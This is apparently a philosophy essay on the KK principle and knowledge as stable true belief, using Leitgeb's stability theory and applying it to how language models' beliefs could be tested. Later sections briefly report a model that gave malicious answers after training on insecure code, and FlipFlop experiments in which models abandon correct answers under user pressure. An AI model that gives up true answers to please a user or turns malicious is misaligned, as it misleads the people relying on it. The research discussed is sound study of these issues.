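*Iteration and Preservation* considers three responses without choosing between them. Someone who accepts both the qualitative thesis and the ban has a new argument for KK. The thesis presents it as an argument from harmony: if nobody can know that she does not know something she knows, the corresponding rule should hold for what she would know on a supposition, and it can hold only if KK is true. Lehrer argued in 1970 that KK deserves support because it simplifies the theory of knowledge, but negative introspection would simplify the theory even more. The argument from harmony avoids this problem because it does not support negative introspection.

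In *Abominable KK Failures*, Dorst reaches the same conclusion from how a certain conditional sounds. Kim, an unconfident student, knows that Padua is in Italy but does not know that she knows it. Dorst assumes that a person like Kim could be certain of exactly the things she is in a position to know, and that anyone who is certain of p and leaves q open is certain that if q, then p. It follows that Kim can know the conditional "If I don't know that Padua is in Italy, it's in Italy." She should then accept a bet that is off if she knows where Padua is, and otherwise wins her a cent if Padua is in Italy and costs her a dollar if it isn't. Dorst compares the conditional to a Moore sentence. Both sound terrible when said about oneself but fine when said about someone else, which suggests that nobody can know either one about herself.

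The thesis urges caution about such evidence, because KK also implies that nobody can know "I don't know whether I know p". Someone who knew this would know that she does not know that she knows p. By KK she could infer that she does not know p, so she would know whether she knows p after all. Yet people say such things. In Washington proceedings on the narcotics trade in 1955, a Senator Daniel asked a Mr Douglas about Melvin Sutton, and Douglas replied, "I am not sure whether I know him or not." Most of the thesis's examples are about knowing people, passwords or how to do something, which is not obviously the same as knowing that something is so. The thesis replies that the two can be linked. For example, if Ana knows the password exactly when she knows that it is "secret", doubt about whether she knows the password brings doubt about whether she knows that it is "secret".

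This is also awkward for the theory of stable true belief. In the plausibility model, nobody is ever unsure whether she knows something, because a person who believes p also believes that she knows it, and a person who does not believe p knows that she does not know it. A defender could say that Douglas was still searching his memory, and that the model describes people who have finished searching.

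### Rejecting the ban

Ordinary knowledge needs no special ban, because knowledge implies truth. If Ana knows that she does not know p, then she does not know p. But what she "knows" on a supposition can be false. Suppose it is 8:40. On the supposition that it is 8:41 or 8:42, she "knows" that it is 8:41. So the ban needs its own defence. Someone who rejects it can keep a weaker rule, that if Ana knows outright that she would not know p on the supposition that q, then she would not know p on that supposition. This rule holds because what she knows outright is true, and it is compatible with failures of KK.

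*Iteration and Preservation* suggests that the choice depends on what conditional knowledge is. The weaker rule is natural if conditional knowledge is just knowledge of a conditional, but if it is a state of mind in its own right, it should be as free of Moorean combinations as any other. I think the clock example supports those who reject the ban. At 8:40, Ana cannot learn that it is 8:41 or 8:42, because that is false. Had it been 8:41, she could have learned this, but then she would have been undecided. The strange combination arises only on the supposition that it is 8:41 or 8:42, and she could not end up in it by learning something true.

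### Rejecting preservation

The qualitative thesis is harder to give up than it looks. *Iteration and Preservation* shows that it holds in three kinds of standard model, which treat knowledge of p conditional on q as certainty of p given q, as knowledge of the conditional "if q, then p", or as the result of AGM revision. But preservation has well-known counterexamples. Suppose someone believes, on independent grounds, that the composers Bizet and Satie were French and that Verdi was Italian. A reliable source tells her that Bizet and Verdi were compatriots. She now thinks they were either both French or both Italian, and she still thinks Satie was French. Then she hears that all three were compatriots. This is consistent with her beliefs, so by preservation she should keep her belief about Satie and conclude that all three were French. But most people would say she should now leave open that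 all three were Italian.

Another reason to reject preservation, suggested by Moore sentences, is that a set of beliefs can be consistent and still not worth holding. A teacher announces that there will be an exam within the next few days and that the students will not know on the morning of the exam that it is that day. If the last morning arrives without an exam, the announcement amounts to "there is an exam today, but you do not know it". On one solution to this puzzle, the students knew at first that the announcement was true but can no longer know it on the last morning.

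The clock example raises a further difficulty if knowing something on a supposition means knowing an ordinary "if" sentence. At 8:40 Ana leaves open 8:39, 8:40 and 8:41, so she knows that if it is 8:39 or 8:42, it is 8:39. Anything she knows is true at every time she leaves open, so this conditional is true at 8:41. But at 8:41 she would leave open 8:40, 8:41 and 8:42, and would know that if it is 8:39 or 8:42, it is 8:42. Both conditionals are therefore true at 8:41, although they contradict each other and she has not ruled out their shared "if" clause. Holguín (2019), in *Indicative Conditionals Without Iterative Epistemology*, argues that widely accepted principles about conditionals conflict in this way with one of the most prominent arguments against KK and similar principles.

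*The Qualitative Thesis* (2022) replies that what a conditional means depends partly on the sentence around it. The words "if it is 8:39 or 8:42" can then mean different things in a report of what Ana knows at 8:40 and in a report of what she knows at 8:41, so the two reports do not conflict. This makes the qualitative thesis compatible with limited powers of discrimination. But anyone who takes this route and still denies KK has to reject the ban.

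### Compared with the stability definition

The argument from preservation does not rely on a definition of knowledge. Someone who agrees with Williamson that knowledge cannot be analysed in terms of belief can still find it persuasive, and it does not imply that the gambler's hunch is knowledge. By contrast, the definition of knowledge as stable true belief already guarantees preservation for plain facts when the news is true.

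The derivation from the definition therefore needs its premises at the level of belief, and each of the earlier counterexamples to KK violates one of them. Preservation for belief fails when Ana is waiting for her parcel, and the belief version of the ban fails when she is calm at the station. If calm Ana learned that the board was blank, she would believe that her train leaves at nine and also that she is the anxious kind, who would not believe this on learning that the board was blank.

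The two routes also differ over false information. The definition requires a belief to remain stable only when the new information is true. In the argument from preservation, the crucial supposition, "I do not know p", is false because Ana does know p. Preservation therefore has to hold for any supposition she has not ruled out, true or false.

Jack read in *The Guardian* that United had won, but he had not ruled out that *The Times* would report a defeat. If he knew the result, then by preservation he would still know it after reading of a defeat in *The Times*. Philosophers who think he lost his knowledge must reject preservation, but those who suspect he still knows can accept it.

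## Stability when belief comes in degrees

Jack was probably not certain that United had won before he opened *The Times*. He might have put the probability at 98 per cent, and the second report would then have lowered it. A plausibility order leaves out such degrees, since it records which of two worlds a person finds more plausible but not by how much. Probabilities record both, and the method for updating them is called *conditioning*. When a person learns q, she gives probability zero to every world where q is false and scales up the rest in proportion so that they add up to one.

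To carry the stability definition over, choose a threshold t between one half and one, and count someone as believing p when she gives it a probability of at least t. Then:

She knows p at w if and only if p is true at w and, for every q that is true at w, the probability of p given q is at least t.

As before, there are finitely many worlds, each with positive probability. Her probabilities are the same whichever world is actual, so she is never wrong about her own degrees of belief.

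### The most damaging truth

Among all the truths at w, one lowers the probability of p the most: "either things are exactly as they are at w, or p is false". No truth at w can rule out w, so at least P(w) always remains on the side of p. The most that can remain on the other side is the whole of P(not-p). This disjunction leaves exactly those two amounts, and the probability of p after learning it is

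P(w) / (P(w) + P(not-p)).

That is at least t exactly when

P(w) ≥ t/(1−t) × P(not-p).

With t at 0.9, the factor t/(1−t) is 9. So Ana knows a true proposition only if the actual world, taken alone, is at least nine times as probable as the proposition's being false. Suppose she wonders whether her train will run today and has four possibilities in mind:

| World | What happens | Probability | Probability that the train runs, given the most damaging truth | Does she know that it runs? |
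|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | An ordinary day | 0.81 | 0.81/0.82 ≈ 0.99 | Yes |
| w | A signal fault, but the train runs | 0.10 | 0.10/0.11 ≈ 0.91 | Yes |
| u | The driver is ill, but a colleague takes over | 0.08 | 0.08/0.09 ≈ 0.89 | No |
| n | The railway cancels the train | 0.01 | 0 | No |

In the actual world, w, Ana knows that her train will run. She knows this in a and w, which have a combined probability of 0.91, so she also believes that she knows it. She then learns that it is not an ordinary day, which leaves w, u and n, with a combined probability of 0.19. The train runs in w and u, so the probability that it runs is now 0.18/0.19, or about 0.95. But w is the only remaining world in which she knew that it would run, so the probability that she knew is 0.10/0.19, or about 0.53. Learning this truth makes her lose the belief that she knew, although no truth could make her lose the belief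 that the train will run. So she knows that the train will run without knowing that she knows it, and the KK principle fails.

On an ordinary day she knows that she knows, but only just, because the most damaging truth lowers the probability that she knows to 0.81/0.90, which is exactly 0.9. She still does not know that she knows that she knows.

In this counterexample, Ana can disregard a world only if the one she is in is at least nine times as probable, and differences too small to meet that threshold can combine into one that does. World w is ten times as probable as n, so at w she can disregard the cancellation. World u is only eight times as probable as n, so at u she cannot. And w is barely more probable than u, so at w she cannot disregard u. Williamson's argument against the KK principle needed this structure, which a transitive plausibility order rules out. Unlike the earlier counterexamples,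 this one does not require Ana to misjudge her own reactions, have worlds she cannot compare, or be able to learn only certain kinds of truth.

Small doubts also add up within a world. Suppose an ordinary day has probability 0.82, a signal fault 0.09 and an ill driver 0.09. On an ordinary day Ana knows that there is no signal fault, since the probability of this given that the driver is well is 0.82/0.91, just over 0.9. She likewise knows that the driver is well. But the probability that both are true is only 0.82, so she does not even believe the conjunction. She can therefore know two things without knowing what follows from them together, which could not happen with a plausibility order.

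### Tossing coins

The definition does not specify how finely to divide the worlds, but whether someone knows something depends on this. Suppose someone in another town tosses a fair coin, and Ana's worlds now include the result. Each world splits into two equally probable worlds. The probability of a cancellation is still 0.01, but the actual world, in which there is a signal fault and the coin landed heads, now has a probability of only 0.05. Ana might learn that either there is a signal fault and the coin landed heads, or the railway has cancelled the train. The probability that the train runs would then fall to 0.05/0.06, or about 0.83. So with the worlds divided this way, she no longer knows that it will run.

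On an ordinary day, she still knows after three tosses that the train will run. A fourth toss reduces the probability of the actual world to about 0.05, which is less than nine times 0.01, so she no longer knows this in any world. The same happens to any proposition that has some chance of being false if the worlds are divided finely enough, so in the limit she knows only what she is certain of.

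Here again, an unrelated matter destroys Ana's knowledge through a disjunction, but this time it can happen without her having a false belief. A plausibility order avoids this particular problem, because if she finds heads and tails equally plausible, both copies of w still rank above both copies of n. Anyone who applied the probabilistic definition to a language model, using the probabilities it gives to its answers, would also have to decide how finely to divide the possibilities.

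### From probabilities back to a ranking

The Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, holds that believing something is assigning it a high enough probability. Its best-known difficulty is the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with eleven tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 10/11 probability of losing. If the threshold for belief is 0.9, Ana believes of each ticket that it will lose, and she also believes that one of them will win. If she believes whatever follows from her beliefs, she believes a contradiction.

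Lin and Kelly's *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning* (2012) uses a three-ticket lottery to show that a higher threshold for small lotteries does not solve the problem. Ticket 1 has a probability of 1/2 of winning, tickets 2 and 3 have 1/4 each, and the threshold for belief is 3/4. Ana therefore believes that ticket 2 will lose and that ticket 3 will lose, and she infers that ticket 1 will win. Then she hears that the organisers have withdrawn ticket 3. The probability that ticket 1 will win rises to 2/3, which is still below the threshold. The probability that ticket 2 will lose falls to 2/3, so she no longer believes that either and cannot use it to infer that ticket 1 will win. She has stopped believing that ticket 1 will win because she learned something that she already believed and that made a win for ticket 1 more likely.

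*The Stability Theory of Belief* (Leitgeb, 2014) avoids both problems by building stability into belief itself. *Probabilistic Stability* (Mierzewski, 2018), a master's thesis, sets out the theory and studies how it fits with belief revision. A set of worlds S is *stable* if the probability of S given q is at least t for every q that is compatible with S and has positive probability. In the simplest version of the theory, a person believes exactly what is true in every world of the smallest stable set.

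According to Mierzewski, Leitgeb adapted the notion from Brian Skyrms's idea of resilience. A probability is resilient if further information would change it little. It need not be high. For example, someone sure that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half, and hearing how earlier tosses landed would not change that. Leitgeb's condition allows the probability of S to change, as long as it does not fall below t.

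The information compatible with S that makes S least probable is that either S is false or the least probable world in S is actual. So S is stable exactly when its least probable world is at least t/(1−t) times as probable as everything outside S. This is the earlier condition for knowledge applied to every world in S, so a stable proposition is one that Ana would know, by the probabilistic definition, in every world where it is true. At a threshold of 0.9, "the train will run" is not stable, because it is true in world u but Ana does not know it there.

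If the threshold is 0.8, the factor is 4, and the calculation for the same four worlds is:

| Set of worlds | Probability of its least probable world | Four times the probability outside it | Is it stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.81 | 0.76 | Yes |
| a, w | 0.10 | 0.36 | No |
| a, w, u | 0.08 | 0.04 | Yes |
| a, w, u, n | 0.01 | 0 | Yes |

No other set is stable. The smallest stable set contains only a, so Ana believes that it is an ordinary day and that her train will run.

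The three stable sets in the table lie one inside another, and Leitgeb proved that stable sets always do. Suppose there are finitely many worlds, and that S and T are stable sets, neither of which contains the other. Then some world x is in S but not in T, and some world y is in T but not in S. Because S is stable and y lies outside it, x must be more probable than y. The same reasoning applied to T shows that y must be more probable than x. This is a contradiction, so one of the sets must contain the other.

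Nested sets give a ranking. The worlds in the smallest stable set go on the top level, those added by the next set on the second, and so on. Here a is at the top, w and u share the second level, and n is at the bottom. Any two worlds are comparable, so the order-based proof of the KK principle applies if Ana revises her beliefs by this ranking. Then, if there is a signal fault or the driver is ill, she knows that her train will run and knows that she knows it.

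The theory also keeps a form of the Lockean thesis. If Ana uses the probability of a stable set as her threshold for belief, she believes exactly the propositions that are true throughout that set. For the set that contains only a, the threshold is 0.81. Every proposition true at a has at least that probability, and every other proposition has at most 0.19. A more complex version of the theory lets a more cautious person choose the second stable set, which has a probability of 0.99, and believe only that the train will run. In a fair lottery, only the set of all possible outcomes is stable, because if Ana learned that the winner was one of two particular tickets, she would give each a probability of one half. She therefore believes that some ticket will win but has no belief about which.

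Leitgeb's theory preserves the KK principle partly because its standard for belief is strict. At the original threshold of 0.9, the only stable set in the train example contains all four worlds. Ana therefore does not believe that her train will run, even though she gives it a probability of 0.99. Without that belief she does not know that it will run, so KK does not require her to know that she knows it. Coin tosses also remain a problem. At a threshold of 0.8, one toss stops her believing that it is an ordinary day, and a second stops her believing that the train will run.

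### Two ways to take in the same news

When a person who has both probabilities and a ranking learns something, she can revise her beliefs by the ranking, or she can condition her probabilities and then work out from the new probabilities what to believe. Lin and Kelly say that a rule for getting from probabilities to beliefs *tracks conditioning* if the two methods always give the same result. They prove that when there are at least three possibilities, no sensible rule tracks conditioning while satisfying both Preservation and *Inclusion*, two of the basic postulates of AGM. Inclusion says that a person who learns q believes only what follows from her old beliefs together with q.

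A rule is sensible in their sense if it meets four conditions. First, it never leads to contradictory beliefs. Second, for each possibility, there is a region of probability assignments, not just isolated points, where a person believes that this possibility is the actual one. Third, there is a region where her beliefs leave several possibilities open. Fourth, if she believes that one possibility is actual, she keeps that belief when her probabilities move straight towards certainty in it. These conditions are weak, and giving up any of them to save AGM would be hard to defend.

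Lin and Kelly use a version of the Ford case to argue that Preservation should be rejected. Suppose that Nogot owns a Ford with probability 4/7, Havit with probability 2/7 and nobody with probability 1/7. On their rule, one world is more plausible than another if it is more than some fixed number of times as probable, say three, and a person believes whatever is true in all the worlds that have no more plausible alternative. The world where Nogot owns a Ford is more plausible than the world where nobody does, but not more plausible than the world where Havit does. So the office worker believes that someone owns a Ford, without believing that it is Nogot. If she learns that it is not Nogot, the Havit world is only twice as probable as the world where nobody owns a Ford, so she stops believing that someone owns one.

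Suppose Havit is the owner. Her belief is true and, unlike in the original story, does not rest on a false belief about Nogot. It still seems too fragile to be knowledge, and their rule implies that it isn't knowledge. No single ranking can give this result, because on a single ranking a person whose beliefs are all true knows everything she believes. Coin tosses also don't affect the rule's verdicts, because they halve the probability of every world and leave the odds unchanged.

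But the KK principle fails on this rule, because the three worlds form the same pattern as Ana's worlds when she was waiting for her parcel. If Nogot is the owner, the office worker knows that someone owns a Ford, but she does not believe that she knows it, because her beliefs don't rule out that Havit is the owner.

Lin and Kelly claim that any theory of rational belief that models this case must violate Preservation. A follower of Leitgeb can answer that the office worker should not have had the belief. Odds of three to one correspond to a threshold of 3/4, and at that threshold only the set of all three worlds is stable. So she would give a probability of 6/7 to someone's owning a Ford but not believe it. The two sides disagree about whether a belief can be rational if it would not survive learning something that the believer has not ruled out.

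### Where Leitgeb's rule and conditioning disagree

Leitgeb's rule is sensible, so the impossibility theorem implies that revision by its ranking cannot always match conditioning. Mierzewski gives an example with a threshold of 0.7 and four worlds with probabilities 0.50, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.33. The smallest stable set contains the first, second and fourth worlds. Suppose the person learns that the fourth is not actual. Her ranking puts the first two worlds on the same level, so revising by it leaves her undecided between them. Conditioning raises the probability of the first to about 0.75, which is enough to make it stable by itself, so she comes to believe it is actual. The results differ because the ranking omits the fact that the first world was about four times as probable as the second.

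Mierzewski shows that raising the threshold after the news does not remove the conflict, because it cannot return her to believing only that one of the first two worlds is actual. The first world alone remains stable up to a threshold of about 0.75, but the pair only up to about 0.71, so any threshold high enough to exclude the stronger belief also excludes the weaker one.

Mierzewski's own repair applies to someone who has kept her ranking but lost her probabilities. To reconstruct them, she might reasonably choose the assignment that adds the least information to the ranking. This is the one with the greatest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly an assignment spreads probability. Mierzewski proves that exactly one such assignment fits any given ranking and threshold, and that conditioning on it always agrees with revising by the ranking. In the example, it gives about 0.29 to each of the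 three worlds on the top level and 0.125 to the other. If she then learns that the fourth world is not actual, both methods leave her undecided between the first two. The repair is partial because it works only if she has forgotten her original probabilities, and someone who still has them has no obvious reason to replace them.

This disagreement doesn't matter for the KK principle, however. Whether Ana updates by conditioning or by revision with Leitgeb's ranking, she knows p exactly when p is true in every world ranked at or above the actual one. One direction of this equivalence follows from Mierzewski's result that a person who conditions always believes at least as much as one who revises by the ranking. A belief that survives revision by every truth therefore also survives conditioning on every truth.

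For the other direction, suppose that p is false in some world at or above the actual one, and let L be that world's level. Ana conditions on the truth that the actual world is not above L. The smallest stable set is now all of L. If some smaller part of L were stable, that part and all the worlds above L together would have been stable from the start, and L would have been two levels. Since p is false somewhere in L, Ana no longer believes p, so she did not know it.

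### The rule that the derivation needs

This result depends on Leitgeb's ranking, but the KK principle also follows from a more general condition, Rational Monotonicity, which failed when Ana was waiting for her parcel. It follows for anyone who has the same probabilities in every world, provided that, whatever she learns, her beliefs are consistent, include what she learned and include everything that follows from them. Mierzewski proves that beliefs formed by conditioning and then taking the smallest stable set satisfy Rational Monotonicity.

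To see why, suppose that Ana knows p, but that on learning some truth q she would no longer believe that she had known it. After learning q, she would then consider possible a world v where she does not know p. At v, there is some truth r that would make her give up p if she learned it. Since "q or r" is true in the actual world, she would still believe p on learning it. If she then considered r possible, Rational Monotonicity would imply that she would also believe p on learning r, which she would not. So on learning "q or r" she would believe that r is false and hence that q is true. By Rational Monotonicity again, she would believe that r is false on learning q. But she would still consider v possible on learning q, and r is true at v, so the supposition is impossible.

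High probability by itself fails the condition in the train example, and the odds-based rule fails it in the Ford case. Leitgeb's rule satisfies it, but violates another principle that looks just as reasonable. According to this principle, a person should already believe a claim if she would believe it whether she learned that a second claim was true or that it was false. Mierzewski gives a counterexample with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Suppose these are the probabilities that Ana's train leaves from platforms 1, 2 and 3, and the threshold is 0.55. If she learned that it was platform 3, she would believe that it was not platform 2. If she learned that it was not platform 3, the probability of platform 1 would rise to about 0.57, so she would believe that it was platform 1, and therefore not platform 2. But before she learns either, she does not believe that it is not platform 2.

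## What belief and information would be in a language model

A language model is a program that takes a text, called its context, and computes a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Whether such a program has stable true beliefs depends on what would count as its believing something, which entity the believer is, and what it would mean for that entity to learn a truth.

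The stability definition is easier to test on models than on people. It concerns what someone would believe on learning each of many truths, but once Ana has heard about the power cut, nobody can find out how she would have reacted to other news instead. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model is easy to reset, so each conversation can begin in the same state. An experimenter can therefore measure B^q p by adding a truth q to the context and asking about p, then reset the model and repeat with another truth.

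### Answers, probabilities and probes

The simplest candidate for a belief is the answer the model gives. On this view, if it writes "Madrid" when someone asks for the capital of Spain, it believes that Madrid is the capital. But models usually pick words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. One can instead ask the question many times and use the share of answers that affirm p.

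This share is different from a degree of confidence. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80 per cent to a patient having kidney disease. If asked whether the patient is more likely than not to have it, the model should say yes every time, not four times in five. To find out how confident the model is, one has to ask it for a number or infer one from several kinds of answer.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models cases from kidney screening, from a game in which players must work out who is secretly a werewolf, and from social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others about a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at certain odds. They then predicted some of a model's answers from the rest, assuming that the answers all depended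 on a single number, the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the best of these, the model's stated probability alone was enough to achieve over 90 per cent of the improvement over guessing. The weaker models' answers were much harder to predict.

So a capable model's stated probability seems to be a good measure of its belief, at least on uncertain matters like these. But the 16 questions all came with the same facts about the case, so a model could answer them consistently and still change its belief as soon as it was given a new fact.

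The choice of candidate also affects whether the KK principle holds. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) count a model as believing something if its confidence in it is high relative to the alternatives. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to one city's being the answer and 0.3 to each of two others. The first city is more probable than either of the others, but the probability that it is not the answer is 0.6. If the alternatives are the other cities, and the model believes whatever holds in the most probable case, its probabilities rank the cases. Learning that some cases are false doesn't change the order of the rest, so the order-based proof of the KK principle can apply. If the only alternative to a claim is that it is false, belief requires a probability above a threshold, and the principle can fail as it did for Ana and the cancelled train.

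Researchers can use a probe to look for beliefs in a language model without relying on its answers. A probe is a separate program that classifies a sentence as true or false using only some of the numbers the model computes while processing that sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

### When an internal state is a belief

A probe may pick up something that merely tends to accompany truth. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards, which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

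| Standard | What it requires | Why it is not enough, or hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | Other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on the test sentences |
| Coherence | The readings fit together logically and do not depend on wording | "Most Westerners believe this" is also roughly coherent |
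| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works for every subject | The internal pattern for truth may differ even between "is" and "is not" sentences |
| Use | The model relies on the state when it produces text | Nobody has a good overall account of how a model arrives at its text |

Their earlier work shows that accuracy alone can mislead. Probes that other researchers had trained on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" were right more than 80 per cent of the time on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. To check whether a model uses the internal state a probe reads, researchers alter that state so that it marks a true sentence as false, and see whether the model's answers get worse. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) reported that such interventions reliably change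 what models do, that probes trained on varied data work across subjects, and that coherence is moderate.

None of the four standards requires a belief to survive new information. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether one should, partly because philosophers agree less about how beliefs should change over time than about how they should fit together at one time. They suggest, citing Leitgeb, that some beliefs should perhaps remain stable within a single interaction. For defining knowledge as stable true belief, it is better to leave stability out of the standards for belief. Otherwise a model that dropped p on learning a truth would never have believed p, and there would be no unstable true beliefs to distinguish from knowledge.

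The accuracy standard creates a different problem, because a probe chosen for giving the right verdict on settled facts may be bad at detecting false beliefs. By Rott's theorem, an agent knows only what it believes more firmly than all its false beliefs, so we have to find those beliefs to work out what it knows. Herrmann and Levinstein leave detecting systematically false beliefs until there is a reliable method for detecting true ones.

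Fierro and colleagues apply five definitions of knowledge from epistemology to language models. None of them requires stability or the absence of defeaters. The closest, taken from the philosopher J. L. Austin, requires a belief to prove itself over time. In an appendix, they use the logic S4 for knowledge, but like Stalnaker, they assume the KK principle rather than derive it.

Some philosophers doubt that models have beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest view on which one can ascribe mental states to models, much as people do to animals, without supposing that these states are equivalent to human ones. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, speaks of "quasi-beliefs". The proof of the KK principle also works for quasi-beliefs, since it requires only that they change in a certain pattern. It does not show whether a model *ought* to follow that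 pattern. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether norms of coherence apply to language models. A defender of the stability definition needs some such norm to exclude the gambler.

### Whose belief it is

Training fixes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it processes any text. The same weights produce very different statements in different conversations, and they do not change when a user tells the model something, which is a reason not to attribute beliefs to the trained model itself. Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, also favour an entity tied to one conversation, but only while the same model is running. If the provider switches models mid-conversation, the new model processes the transcript from the beginning and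 computes its own internal states. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then hosts a second mind.

Suppose the answer about Madrid changes just after such a switch. Nobody has given up a belief on Beckmann and Butlin's view, while on Chalmers's view somebody may have, but not by learning anything. Either way, the change is not evidence about stability, so an experimenter should use the same model throughout and treat that model with a particular starting context as the believer.

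A model's own reasoning can also change its beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case was associated with which piece of reasoning the model had just written, although no new facts had entered the context. A single answer with q and a single answer without it may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to q, so a fair comparison has to repeat both. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues study whether beliefs stay consistent as the context grows. They warn that tests using questions with known answers mix up a model's consistency with its ability to solve the task.

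A belief might also belong to a character. Beckmann and Butlin describe *personas*, which are stable profiles of values and traits, such as that of the helpful assistant developers train models to be. On one of their proposals, a mind is a stretch of a conversation in which the model keeps to a single persona. On another, it includes every such stretch with the same model and persona, across all conversations. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that both proposals require personas to have boundaries inside the model that are distinct and stable enough, and that Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence for this preliminary.

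Models can learn from further training as well as from context. Adding a truth to the context is closer to learning q in the plausibility model, because it does not change the weights. Training does change them, and may change the plausibility order too. Beckmann and Butlin describe a model that began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions after researchers trained it on examples of insecure computer code, though nothing in the code implied those answers. If a model stops affirming p after training on q, it may have changed in many ways besides learning q, so the result does not show that its belief in p was unstable.

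### Five kinds of added context

Not everything an experimenter can add to the context is a truth. The table takes p to be "Madrid is the capital of Spain".

| Kind of context | Example | Does it test stability? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant truth | The Spanish court moved to Valladolid in 1601 | Yes |
| Irrelevant truth | Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain | Yes |
| Falsehood | An article reports that Barcelona became the capital last year | Only through the truth that the article reports this |
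| Pressure without content | "Are you sure?" | Only through the truth that someone asked |
| Instruction to play a role | "Answer as a courtier in Valladolid in 1603" | Not through the answers |

Irrelevant truths can test both whether a model's belief is stable and whether the model revises its beliefs by a single plausibility ranking. On such a ranking, learning something already believed changes nothing. A model might believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. If it reads the fact about water and then names a different capital, its belief about Madrid was unstable, and it is not revising its beliefs by a single ranking. The order-based proof of the KK principle would then not apply to it.

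False information doesn't count under the definition, but it is still true that a false article contains its claim. That truth is a misleading defeater, like the testimony of Tom Grabit's mother. If every truth counts, a model that stops believing that Madrid is the capital after reading the article did not know that it was. However, the definition concerns truths that held before the news arrived, and an article that the experimenter wrote for the test did not exist then. An invented article is more like the remark that Ana's colleague nearly made. It shows how the model would have reacted if the world had been slightly different, which is relevant to Das's condition that a knower could not *easily* have lost her belief. An article from a real website does not raise this problem.

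People tend to ask "Are you sure?" when they suspect a mistake, so being asked can be weak evidence against p, even though the question asserts nothing. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, study more elaborate pressure that also contains no evidence about the claim itself. In one argument, the user gets the model to agree that they are partners and that partners share their beliefs. In another, the user argues that the model has no real knowledge and so cannot be sure of anything. This second user resembles Rott's sceptic, whose remarks do not count as information under the stability definition.

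Sokol and colleagues also have a useful rule for deciding when a model has given up a belief. Openly suspending judgement counts, but admitting uncertainty while still affirming the claim does not. This matches the definition, under which Ana loses a belief as soon as she becomes undecided. But their question is different, since the core beliefs they look for need not be true.

An instruction to play a role is neither true nor false. If a model playing a courtier names Valladolid as Spain's capital, it may be correctly reporting what a courtier would have said. Its answer therefore cannot show whether it still believes that Madrid is the capital, although a probe of its internal states might. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that prompts to play historical figures changed what models said but had little effect on probe readings.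 However, Beckmann and Butlin cite results that suggest the way a model internally marks truth depends on the persona.

### Why no test covers every truth

The definition requires a belief to persist whichever truth the model is given, and there are too many truths to test them all. Fierro and colleagues recommend testing a large enough sample of propositions. The sample must be larger to rule out rarer failures.

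Suppose an experimenter draws n contexts independently from some collection, and the model keeps its belief in all of them. If a proportion r of the contexts in the collection would change the belief, the chance of seeing no change is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on r is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is about 3/n for large n. The bound is therefore about 1 per cent after 300 contexts without a change, and about 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

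The bound holds only for contexts drawn in the same way as those tested. Testing a model on three hundred sentences from an encyclopedia doesn't show how it would respond to court records or to long arguments about partnership. The sample is also unlikely to include the disjunctions that are most effective at undermining beliefs in the proofs, such as "either Madrid is not the capital of Spain or the Spanish court moved to Valladolid in 1601". This disjunction is true because its second half is true, but a model that firmly believed the second half to be false might stop believing that Madrid is the capital after reading it.

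Under the definition, a single truth that removes the belief shows that it was not knowledge, so a low rate of change is not enough, even within the collection. One can search for such a truth deliberately, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. The sampling bound fits Das's weaker condition better. If the collection resembles the texts a model ordinarily processes, a rate below 1 per cent is some evidence that the model could not easily have lost the belief. But safety from defeat does not imply the KK principle, so this evidence would not show that the model also knows that it knows.

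## Whether models keep correct answers when context is added

In many experiments, researchers ask a language model a question, add something to its context and check whether the answer changes. Most add pressure or false statements, and few add only truths, which is what the stability definition calls for.

A test of stability also has to start from questions the model got right, because only a correct answer can express a true belief. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because it stays the same if a model loses ten true beliefs and corrects ten wrong answers.

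### Pressure from the user

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) introduced the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?*. A model answers a question that has a fixed set of possible answers. A simulated user then challenges it with a stock phrase, and the model either confirms its answer or changes it. The researchers ran 67,640 conversations with ten models, seven sets of questions and five challenges, and left out cases where a model had done barely better than chance. On average, the models changed 46 per cent of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

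All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their correct ones. GPT-4, the most accurate, changed 30 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its correct ones. Its accuracy still fell, because it had initially answered about 88 of every hundred questions correctly. It therefore lost about nine correct answers per hundred questions and could have corrected at most three or four wrong ones.

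The wording of the challenge made a large difference. The models gave up 25 per cent of their correct answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 54 per cent when asked "I don't think so, are you sure?" The longer challenge includes the user's disagreement, so it adds information as well as pressure.

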